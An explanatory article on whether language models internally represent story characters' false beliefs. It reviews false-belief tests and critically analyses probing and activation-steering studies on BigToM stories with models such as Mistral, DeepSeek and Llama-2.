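# Internal representations of characters' beliefs and mental states in language models

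## False-belief stories and how a model's internal states are studied

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and emotions to someone, and to predict from them what that person will do. Psychologists often test it with a short story about a character with a false belief. In the best-known one, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The correct prediction is that Sally will look in the basket when she comes back, because she did not see Anne move the marble.

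Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now usually give that answer too. This raises the question of whether a model's internal calculations represent what Sally believes separately from where the marble is. A second question is whether such a representation would show anything about the model's own mental states, such as whether it believes or feels anything. Experiments on a model's internal calculations bear directly on the first question. Answering the second also requires an account of what it takes to be in a mental state.

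### The task, and why the belief has to be wrong

The term "theory of mind" goes back to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have one. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out at what age children come to understand other people's beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the procedure in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The child watches a character put an object in one place, sees the object move to another place while the character is absent, and then indicates where the character will look for it. Children start to get this right between the ages of four and six. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used the task in a 1985 study of autistic children, and their version, with characters named Sally and Anne, became the standard one. In a related task, called the unexpected-contents task, a child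 learns that a crayon box holds sweets and then has to say what someone who has not looked inside will think it holds.

If Sally had stayed in the room and watched, she would look in the box, and anyone who knows where the marble is could answer correctly without thinking about her. A true belief and the facts lead to the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which of them the respondent relied on. In 2020 François Quesque and Yves Rossetti turned this into a rule that a valid test must ask about a mental state that differs from the respondent's own, and that no process simpler than theory of mind should be enough to pass it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) applies this rule to language models.

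The requirement about simpler processes is much harder to meet than the other. A respondent who always named the first hiding place would pass every story of the Sally type. Careful tests therefore add control stories in which the character's belief is true. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) uses such a pair to illustrate a failure of ChatGPT. In both stories, Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B, but Natalie is out of the room during the move in only one of them. Only a respondent who keeps track of what Natalie saw will get both right.

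Even adults do not perfectly separate what they know from what a character believes. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found in 2007 that people who knew where an object was overestimated the chance that a mistaken character would search there, according to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What correct answers leave open

The dispute over language models began with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), which tested a series of models on 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of them, roughly the level of children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds. Because nobody had built theory of mind into these models, Kosinski suggested that it might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

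*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) made the test much stricter. Each of its 40 tasks consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four. A model earned credit for a task only if it got all eight right. A GPT-3 version from November 2022 solved only 20% of the tasks, far less than its predecessor had managed on the easier test, while GPT-4 solved 75% and again matched six-year-olds. The drop suggests that part of the early success came from something simpler than following a character's beliefs, though GPT-4's score is harder to explain that way.

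According to Kosinski, the outcome means that either the models have theory of mind or the tests psychologists have relied on for decades do not measure it.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) took stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and altered details that ought to change the answer. In one original story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model gave a 99% probability that she believes it is full of chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave chocolate a 95% probability. When he had Sam fill the bag and write the label herself, it gave chocolate 87%. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and the model gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket. The model did favour popcorn in the transparent-bag story when the sentence to complete was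 about what Sam loves eating.

Ullman compares this to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be 99%, but the one failure shows that it never learned to multiply. As for the dilemma, he argues that a test can be valid for people and still prove little about a machine, since we know something about how people arrive at their answers and may have good reason to suspect that the machine does so differently.

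Other researchers found evidence on both sides. Natalie Shapira and colleagues stress-tested models in 2024 and also read the fragility as a sign of shortcuts, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). Also in 2024, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, by James Strachan and colleagues, compared models with 1,907 people on a broad set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but was weak at recognising a faux pas. Follow-up experiments traced that weakness to excessive caution about committing to a conclusion rather than a failure to draw the inference. Keller and Eisenmann note critics' reply that the older tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. They also report evidence against Ullman's view from Pi and colleagues, who found in 2025 that many errors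 on his altered stories disappear once the text makes explicit that a person can see into a transparent bag. A model that fails such a story may handle beliefs correctly but fail to infer that the bag's contents are visible.

The argument continues with newer models. De Haan and colleagues wrote fresh stories on Ullman's patterns and gave them to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, testing Claude both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All of them passed the ordinary Sally stories, and most handled the transparent container when the question was about its contents. But when someone moved an object between see-through containers, only GPT-5 got at least half marks, and every model failed when the object lay on the furniture rather than in it, in plain view of the returning character. In its reasoning about one such story, Claude wrongly called it a "classic false belief task".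 There were only two stories of each kind, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that the models have difficulty picturing the scene.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives current models a harder test. The researchers noticed that a question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" can be quite easy, because if all four watched the cake's last move together, and knew it, that one event determines the answer. So they wrote stories in which each added "thinks" depends on a different event. Without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92.0% of the simplest questions, which were about one person's belief, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 69.5%. The average over four models fell from 73.5% on these questions to 20.0% on those with four nested beliefs, but rose to 60.5% on the latter when the models could reason at length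 first. Human participants, who could not reread the stories, got 6.7% of the four-level questions right, so the models' low scores don't prove that they lack theory of mind.

Scores of this kind don't show how a choice was made. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that a person and a model can make identical choices through different processes. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend the approach of animal research, where investigators rule out simpler explanations one by one and look for converging evidence. With language models, researchers can also record every intermediate number, change any of them, and run the same story again, which is seldom possible with animals or children.

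### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer performs the same kind of calculation, but with different settings learned in training. An activation is the list of numbers the model has computed for a given token at a given layer.

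Within a layer, two things happen to the list at each position. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second component processes what is now there. Suppose h is the list that enters the layer, a the contribution of the attention heads and m that of the second component. The list that leaves the layer is then

h′ = h + a + m.

Each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and every later layer takes it as input. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. Ullman's percentages are probabilities of this kind.

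Attention heads matter most for stories because they can bring in information from earlier words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat". Its activation may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, but if "baseball" came earlier, attention can bring in that context and the animal features may fade. Similarly, when a model completes "Sally will look for the marble in the", the heads can fetch information from the words "basket" and "box" much earlier in the story. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activation at "basket" in the first sentence cannot contain anything about Anne's later move. Anything the model computes about Sally's mistake must therefore be at later positions.

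You and colleagues used this to trace which parts of a story a model's answers depend on. In Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, two models whose internals researchers can inspect, they blocked attention to one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had answered a nested question correctly, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event made the right answer more than 100,000 times less probable. When it had wrongly given the answer to a question with fewer nested beliefs, hiding the paragraph that determined that answer usually had the largest effect. These results show which paragraphs the models relied on, but not yet how they represented a character's belief.

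### Readable, changeable, used

Three claims about that form are easy to run together, and they need different evidence.

Information is *readable* if someone can recover it from the activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. A researcher might record activations from hundreds of stories, train a probe to tell whether the character's belief is true, and test it on new stories. If the probe does clearly better than chance, the activations contain information about the character's belief, or at least about something correlated with it in those stories. This does not show whether the model uses the information.

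A representation of a character's belief is *changeable* if altering the activations changes the model's answer in the expected way. In steering, the researcher adds a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation, to the activation while the model runs. If the answer then changes from "box" to "basket", the addition caused the change. But a large enough addition can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, or make "basket" more likely whatever the question.

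The model *uses* the information if, on unaltered text, it computes the information itself and its answer depends on it. Researchers can test this with an interchange intervention, in which they run the model on two stories and replace part of the activation in one with the matching part from the other. Suppose Sally missed the marble being moved in one story and saw it in the other. If the replaced part represents Sally's belief, the swap should change the model's answer about where Sally thinks the marble is, but not its answer about where the marble really is. Both values come from the model's own processing, so the test stays closer to normal operation than steering does, though the swapped part may carry more information than the researcher intended.

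Information can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it, and editing activations can change an answer without acting through the process that normally produces it. For comparison, a passer-by can tell the hour from a church tower's shadow, but the clock's bells don't depend on the shadow. Someone can also ring a bell by hand, though that isn't how it rings at noon. The clockwork normally drives the bells, and turning the right wheel forward by an hour makes them strike once more, just as they do when an hour passes. Researchers have read characters' beliefs from activations and changed answers by editing them, but it takes more work to establish how far models use those same representations.

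### Attributing a state and having it

None of this evidence is yet about the model's own mental states. A doctor who examines a man with a broken wrist knows that he is in pain without feeling any herself. She can judge how bad his pain is, predict that he will flinch when she touches the wrist, and choose a painkiller.

Attributing a mental state to someone means representing them as being in it, in a way that can guide predictions about them. A person can do this without being in that state themselves. For example, a reader who understands the marble story attributes to Sally the belief that the marble is in the basket, but does not share that belief.

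The reader does have a belief *about* Sally, just as the doctor has one about her patient, and this makes belief a more awkward case than pain. We assume that a person who attributes a belief also has beliefs. Whether a language model has them is part of what is in dispute, and philosophers disagree about whether something with no mental states of its own could attribute any. De Haan and colleagues count acting as if one had a skill as having it, and leave aside what, if anything, a model experiences. That rule is workable for measuring how well a model predicts where Sally will look, but it would not work for deciding whether the doctor's patient is in pain, because it would count someone who pretends convincingly as being in pain.

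## Decoding and editing a character's belief

Research on reading characters' beliefs from a model's activations largely goes back to Zhu, Zhang and Wang's *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (ICML 2024). They tested whether a simple classifier could predict what a character believes from the activations, and whether editing those activations would change the model's answers. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, which were small for their time at about seven billion parameters each. Both models often failed false-belief questions, so their activations may carry information about a character's belief that their answers don't reflect.

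### Noor and the swapped milk

The stories came from BigToM, a dataset of 5,000 questions that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. They thought earlier tests had too few items or too few control conditions, or had probably leaked into the models' training data. To get many stories with built-in controls, they wrote a template in which a character wants something and sees an object in a certain state, an event changes that state, and the character either notices or doesn't. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, writing one sentence for each slot, and the researchers combined the sentences into 25 versions of each story.

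In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk to make a cappuccino. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the last sentence, Noor either sees the swap (the true-belief version) or does not (the false-belief version). The question is whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk.

People who compared the stories with tests by human researchers rated them about as good or better. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that around 3% contain errors of common sense. (In one, a gust of wind hardens the soil at an archaeological dig.)

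Gandhi and colleagues count a correct answer on the false-belief version only if the model also gets the true-belief version right, to catch models that always name the original state. GPT-4 answered both correctly in 97% of the stories. Zhu and colleagues report that Mistral did so in 31%. Mistral was right 95% of the time when the character had noticed the change but only 33% of the time when the character had missed it, so it mostly named the object's actual state.

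For their probing experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the question with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." Each pair of story and statement has two labels. The protagonist label indicates whether the character believes the statement, and the oracle label whether it is true in the story.

| Story | Statement about the pitcher | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
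| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | false | false |
| Noor misses the swap | almond milk | false | true |
| Noor misses the swap | oat milk | true | false |

The oracle label is easier to work out than the protagonist label. The pitcher contains almond milk in both versions, so the oracle label is "true" for the almond statement and "false" for the oat statement, regardless of what Noor saw. A classifier could get it right by detecting whether the statement describes the pitcher before or after the event. To get the protagonist label right, the classifier has to combine the statement with what Noor saw.

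### Reading the labels from attention heads

Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral each story followed by one statement, with no question or instruction. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. Then they trained a separate linear probe on each head, using logistic regression:

p = σ(w · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the head's list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability p that the label is "true". Training adjusts w and b to bring p as close as possible to the correct labels. The researchers then tested each probe on stories not used in training, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

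Many heads in all but the earliest layers carried the oracle label, and the best were in the middle layers. For the protagonist label, most heads were no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on 100 different splits of the data, the best head averaged 97.8% for the oracle label and 78.3% for the protagonist label. Accuracy on the protagonist label was similar for the two versions of the stories, at 80.7% for true beliefs and 76.2% for false ones.

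The 78% accuracy can be compared with 75%, the most a probe using a weighted sum could score if a head carried only whether the statement matches the pitcher's real contents and whether Noor saw the swap. When Noor saw the swap, a match with reality should count towards "true", but when she missed it, the same match should count against. A single weight cannot do both, so the probe would get at most three of the table's four rows right. Zhu and colleagues don't make this argument, but they also chose 75% as the baseline for their significance tests, and their ten best heads all beat it. Those heads therefore seem to carry something closer to Noor's belief than the two separate facts, though the margin is only a few percentage points.

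The researchers also trained a four-way probe that predicts both labels at once. It has a list of weights and a constant for each row of the table, and it calculates the probability of row k as

p_k = e^(w_k · x + b_k) / (the sum of the same expression over all four rows).

The best head averaged 79.0% on this task, where guessing would give 25%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that some heads encode the beliefs of both the character and an all-knowing observer. But the four combinations of labels correspond exactly to the four combinations of story version and statement. A four-way probe can therefore succeed by detecting the story version and the statement separately, even if the head doesn't combine them into a belief. This matters for the editing experiments because the direction that changed the answers most came from this probe.

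DeepSeek's results were broadly similar, with the oracle label again easier to read. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network raised the accuracies for Mistral, so a linear probe misses some of the information. The researchers also tried ToMi, an older dataset of short stories closer to the Sally type. In one, Owen moves a belt from a bathtub to an envelope after Evelyn has left the cellar. Heads that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86. This makes it less likely that the probes depend entirely on BigToM's phrasing, but a proper test requires control tasks and deliberate changes of wording.

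Zhu and colleagues interpret the oracle label as reflecting the model's own belief, which is why their title includes the word "self". The probe results don't require this interpretation, since a model can have information about what is true in a story without believing it.

### Adding a direction while the model answers

To find out whether this information has any effect, Zhu and colleagues steered the models with a method that Kenneth Li and colleagues had developed in 2023 to make answers more truthful. They first picked the heads with the most accurate probes, 16 of them in Mistral's case. Each time the model was about to produce a token, they changed the output x of each chosen head to

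x′ = x + α s θ.

Here θ is the direction to add, s is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 5, the edit moves the activation by five standard deviations. The model then feeds x′ into the residual stream in place of x.

They compared four choices of θ. The first was random, and the second was the protagonist probe's weights, which point towards "true for the character". The third was the oracle probe's weights with their signs reversed, which point towards "false in the story". The fourth came from the four-way probe and points towards "true for the character and false in the story", the bottom row of the table.

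The test used 100 stories, each in both versions, that the researchers had not used for the probes. The question now came with two options, marked a) and b). The figures are the share of correct answers on BigToM's Forward Belief task, in which the model has to infer a character's belief from what the character saw.

| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
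|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| True for the character | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| False in the story | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| True for the character, false in the story | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Adding the last direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, from 0.33 to 0.66. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but the share of stories with both answers correct still rose from 0.31 to 0.58. Adding the random direction did almost nothing, so the effect depends on which direction is added. The edit also did not disrupt the model in general. Mistral scored 57.5% on MMLU, a large exam-style test of knowledge, without the edit and 57.7% with it.

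The plain protagonist direction also did almost nothing, which is the result that fits worst with the view that the researchers were editing Noor's belief. Pushing the model towards whatever is true for Noor should help in both versions, by favouring almond milk when she saw the swap and oat milk when she didn't. Zhu and colleagues suggest that strong signals about the oracle label may have masked the effect. The direction that worked includes "false in the story", which fits only the false-belief version, because a character who noticed the change believes nothing false about it. We would also expect accuracy to rise on false beliefs and fall on true ones if the edit only pushed the model away from the real state and towards the original one.

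### What the edit reveals about Mistral

Even so, such a push can't account for Mistral's results by itself, because the researchers add the same list of numbers whether or not Noor saw the swap. If steered Mistral answers "almond milk" in one version and "oat milk" in the other, the difference has to come from how it processes the two texts.

Suppose Mistral gives "oat milk" a score of −5 when Noor saw the swap and −1 when she missed it, and answers "oat milk" only when the score is above zero. It then says "almond milk" both times. Adding 2 to both scores makes them −3 and +1, so both answers become correct. The edit works by shifting the scores relative to the threshold, so that a difference already present in the model changes its answers. If this explanation is right, the rise from 31 to 58 stories is good evidence that Mistral often represented whether the character had noticed the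 change, even when its unedited answer didn't reflect it.

The scores also depend partly on answer format. Zhu and colleagues list every answer that steering changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, including 33 false-belief stories that Mistral got right only after steering. In 13 of these, the unsteered model had chosen the wrong letter but written the right belief next to it. For example, when a cat had crushed Juan's tomatoes without his noticing, Mistral picked the option for crushed tomatoes and then wrote that Juan believes they are ripe and perfect. Steering fixed the mismatch between letter and words in these cases. Format also affected three of the ten true-belief stories that Mistral got wrong only after steering, including Noor's. In these, the steered reply started with the correct letter but left out the text of the option, and the grader marked it as wrong.

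### DeepSeek: better reasoning or a different leaning?

DeepSeek's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.74, an improvement almost as good as Mistral's, but the number of stories in which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37 to 38. The random direction did slightly better, with 40, and the "false in the story" direction got 44. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy, so the analysis below is not theirs, though it relies entirely on their published scores and answers.

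If steered DeepSeek's success on one version of a story were independent of its success on the other, it would have got both right in about 47% of stories (0.63 × 0.74). It got both right in 38%, close to the minimum of 37% possible with accuracies of 63% and 74%. Before steering, it got both right in 37% of stories, slightly above the 34% expected under independence.

The three scores for each condition are enough to work out how the 100 stories divide up.

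| Result for the story | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 37 | 38 |
| Only the false-belief version right | 10 | 36 |
| Only the true-belief version right | 36 | 25 |
| Both versions wrong | 17 | 1 |

When a model gets only the false-belief version right, it has named the original state in both versions ("oat milk" in Noor's case). DeepSeek did this in 10 stories before steering and 36 after. Most of the gain on false beliefs therefore came in stories where DeepSeek answered wrongly when the character *had* noticed the change. If steering had made DeepSeek better at following what characters notice, the count in the first row should have grown.

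Steering also moved DeepSeek's answers towards option a). It changed whether the answer was correct in 59 cases across the two versions, and 56 of these changes were from option b) to option a). Only 48 were towards the original state and 38 towards the correct answer, so the option letter predicts the changes better than either.

The same pattern appears in the stories where DeepSeek got both answers right. Their number only rose from 37 to 38, but DeepSeek lost 19 of the original stories and gained 20 others. The correct option was b) in all 19 stories it lost and a) in at least 18 of the 20 it gained.

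The two-version test doesn't protect against a preference for one option letter. In every story that Zhu and colleagues print in both versions, the correct option has the same letter in each, so a model that always answered a) would pass both versions whenever a) was correct.

Other work makes it plausible that the letters have an effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets of two-option questions. To get a direction, they subtracted the activations at the unwanted option from those at the wanted one and averaged the differences. Each letter stood for the wanted option equally often. Even so, the direction often moved the model more easily towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect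 for almost half the questions. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes without lettered options, so a preference for a) would have to arise differently, but Tan and colleagues' result shows that balanced training data do not rule out such a preference.

The evidence that DeepSeek's reasoning didn't improve is incomplete. Its correct answers rose from 120 to 137 out of 200, and the stories with both versions wrong almost disappeared. The push towards a) may have cancelled an earlier bias towards b) and let some real sensitivity to the story show, as the threshold shift may have done in Mistral. Running the same questions with the options in reverse order would help to settle this. But a bias towards a) and a bias towards the original state are together enough to explain most of the change, without any better reasoning about characters. Mistral shows no comparable bias towards one letter,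 since 18 of its 33 gains on false beliefs went to a) and 15 to b).

### From beliefs to actions and back

BigToM also asks about beliefs indirectly. In Forward Action questions, the model has to predict what the character will do, which depends on what the character wants and believes. In Backward Belief questions, the model has to infer what the character believes from what the character does, without being told whether the character noticed the event. In one example, Mei sees an oyster that should contain a pearl. An octopus opens it and there is nothing inside, but Mei then dives down to collect it, so presumably she still expects a pearl. Such inferences are less certain, and according to Gandhi and colleagues even people got only 82% right for true beliefs and 72% for false ones.

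While the models answered these two other kinds of question, Zhu and colleagues added the direction they had found with the direct belief questions.

| Task and model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Action, Mistral | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Forward Action, DeepSeek | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
| Backward Belief, Mistral | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.22 → 0.38 | 0.16 → 0.22 |
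| Backward Belief, DeepSeek | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.29 → 0.28 |

The results for actions are more encouraging. Both models improved on false beliefs and lost little on true ones. Mistral did slightly better on both versions with the borrowed direction (0.33) than with one the researchers derived from action questions (0.31). Since the options now describe actions, a direction that only favoured the words "oat milk" should not have transferred so well. A direction that favoured whatever fits the original situation still could have, because a character who missed the change acts as though nothing had happened.

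In the backward task, Mistral's accuracy rose 16 percentage points on false beliefs and fell 18 on true ones, while DeepSeek's rose 7 and fell 7. This looks mostly like an exchange of one kind of error for the other. Mistral got both versions right more often, but still in only 22% of the stories. On ToMi, the same direction raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, and its accuracy on all questions from 66.0% to 67.9%.

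Zhu and colleagues measured which words in a story most influenced the activations along the direction. The most influential words included those for the character's desire and first action, the event that changes things, and whether the character noticed it. These words are needed to infer the character's belief, and all three tasks depend on them, which may explain why the direction transfers. But the same words would also be expected to matter if the direction combined "the statement describes the original state" with "the character missed the change", which the four-way probe allows.

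### Why a probe and an edit are not enough

Zhu and colleagues showed that the protagonist label is *readable* from some of Mistral's heads, and that Mistral's answers are *changeable* through a related direction. These results don't show that Mistral *uses* that direction on unaltered text. In some known cases, a model carries readable information about a belief but computes its answer by another route. In this study, the plain protagonist direction was the most direct candidate for a representation of the protagonist's belief. It could be read, but adding it had hardly any effect.

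Higher scores on false-belief questions are also weak evidence unless we know which answers changed. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) reports that steering Gemma-3-4B, a newer small model, raised its accuracy on 1,000 BigToM belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. If the questions had the usual two options, both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. In the steered model, probes for 45 kinds of mental activity gave higher readings for perceiving and valuing emotions and lower readings for questioning. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding underlies the model's theory of mind. But adding a steering direction to the activations can raise a probe's reading simply because that direction overlaps with the probe's. To show that emotional processing produced the better answers, researchers would have to block it and check whether the improvement disappeared.

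*CoSToM* (2026) uses a more powerful method. It first locates the layers that matter for theory of mind, then trains the model's internal activations to match the correct mental states. This may well be a better way to improve a model. But it gives worse evidence about what the model represented beforehand, because the training supplies the right answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues' fixed direction contains no information about whether Noor saw the swap.

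An interchange intervention between the two versions of Noor's story would better test whether Mistral uses a representation of her belief. Tracing a whole computation this way requires stories whose parts correspond closely enough to be swapped one at a time. According to *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), BigToM's stories lack the coherent structure that causal analysis requires.

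## Whether the decoded beliefs survive controls and changes of wording

The best probe in Zhu and colleagues' experiments labelled about 78% of statements correctly according to what the character believed. A probe could score that well without decoding a belief from the activations. It might learn the task itself, because probes on large models have thousands of weights, enough to fit arbitrary labels on a few hundred examples. It might also rely on a surface cue. The false-belief version of Noor's story ends with "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk." The activations probably encode the phrase "does not see" whether or not the model has worked out anything about Noor's beliefs.

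### Testing a probe with arbitrary labels

Researchers who study grammar in language models met the first problem earlier. A probe may seem to find in the activations that "walk" is a verb when it has only learned to recognise the word and stored the answer, to use an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might always count as an adjective, for instance. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The researcher then calculates

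selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, its high accuracy is weak evidence of what the model represents, since the probe could have learned most of the answers by itself.

Some papers criticise the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a look-up table can do well on a control task without learning any weights, by returning the label each word had in the training data and guessing only for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), control tasks lose their purpose when none of the test words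 occurred in training, because memorised labels are then useless. A similar problem arises when researchers test belief probes on new stories.

### Twelve models and four changes to the prompt

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the BigToM probing experiment on twelve models and added controls. Six were Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each tested before and after training as a chatbot. The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, including one chat version. None of these models is recent, because much of the work first appeared in a workshop paper, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024). The probes read the whole residual stream at the last token instead of single attention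 heads.

The oracle label, which marks whether a statement is true in the story, was easy to decode in every model, with 95% accuracy even for the smallest Pythia. The protagonist label became decodable only in the middle layers, and accuracy varied greatly between models. It reached around 80% for Llama-2-13B but only about 60% for Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less text. Chat training raised accuracy at each model's best layer by 20.0 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, 11.2 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 5.0 for the largest.

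The researchers then repeated the probing with four changes to the prompt:

- ten random tokens before the statement
- a second statement, taken from an unrelated story
- a note that the statement refers to the end of the story
- a sentence giving the character's initial belief, such as "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk"

The sentence about the initial belief generally made the protagonist label easier to decode, and the other three changes generally made it harder. Accuracy for the oracle label stayed high, at around 95% even with the unrelated statement.

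The random tokens and the note about time don't change what Noor believes, so the lower accuracy suggests that the information is fragile. The effect of the unrelated statement is weaker evidence, because the prompt then contains two statements and the label concerns only one. Adding the initial belief may improve accuracy partly through word matching, since the added sentence contains the right answer whenever Noor misses the swap. Training a probe on one wording and testing it on another would be a harder test of whether the same direction represents the belief in both.

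### What the two controls exclude

For their first control, Bortoletto and colleagues randomly shuffled the protagonist labels, then trained and tested probes on them. These probes scored at chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the real probes capture structured beliefs and not spurious correlations.

But the control would have given this result in any case, because shuffling leaves a test story's label unrelated to its text, and no probe can predict such a label, however much it memorised in training. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by giving each word a fixed label, so that a label memorised in training is still correct when the word appears again. Shuffling also doesn't test whether a probe relies on surface cues such as "does not see", because it breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, including those cues.

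A closer equivalent of their control task would still use a rule, but a meaningless one. For example, the label could be "true" if either the character noticed the change or the character is a woman, but not both. If probes learned this rule as easily as the protagonist label, their success would only show that many combinations of facts are easy to read from the activations.

The second control is more informative. The researchers reduced each activation to its 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and trained new probes on those. The new probes generally recovered most of the original accuracy with far fewer weights, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. However, the probes could still be using a surface cue, such as whether the story contains "sees" or "does not see", because that cue may well account for one of the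 larger differences between activations.

The probes also seem to have picked up misleading patterns, since in the early layers they did worse than guessing on the protagonist label. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and report that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and raised all such scores to 50%. But a probe that has only fitted noise should score near 50% on a balanced yes-or-no question. A probe that scores clearly below that must have learned a pattern from the training stories that predicted the wrong answer in the test stories.

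Nevertheless, the better Llama-2 results strengthen Zhu and colleagues' case in one respect. Their best head barely beat the 75% that a linear probe could reach from two separate facts, whether the statement matches reality and whether the character noticed the change. The Llama-2 chat models scored from a little over 80% to about 90% in their best layers, so they seem to combine the two facts, though Pythia's scores give no evidence that it does.

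### Repairing wrong answers

Bortoletto and colleagues also edited the activations, with a method called contrastive activation addition. Like Tan and colleagues, they averaged differences between activations, in this case between a story followed by a right answer and the same story followed by a wrong one:

v = average of [a(story, right answer) − a(story, wrong answer)].

They then added a multiple of v to the residual stream at every token of the model's answer. The table compares this with Zhu and colleagues' method of steering selected attention heads. The figures are the percentages of questions about the character's belief that the model answered correctly.

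| Model | Edit | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Llama-2-7B | Selected heads | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Llama-2-7B | Average difference | 66 | 71 | 54 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | None | 84 | 56 | 47 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Selected heads | 84 | 65 | 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Average difference | 97 | 94 | 91 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | None | 69 | 75 | 56 |
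| Llama-2-70B-chat | Selected heads | 69 | 76 | 59 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Average difference | 92 | 97 | 89 |

Unedited Llama-2-7B got either both versions of a story right or both wrong, as would a model that always chose the same option letter. Its rise from 44 to 54 is therefore weak evidence about beliefs.

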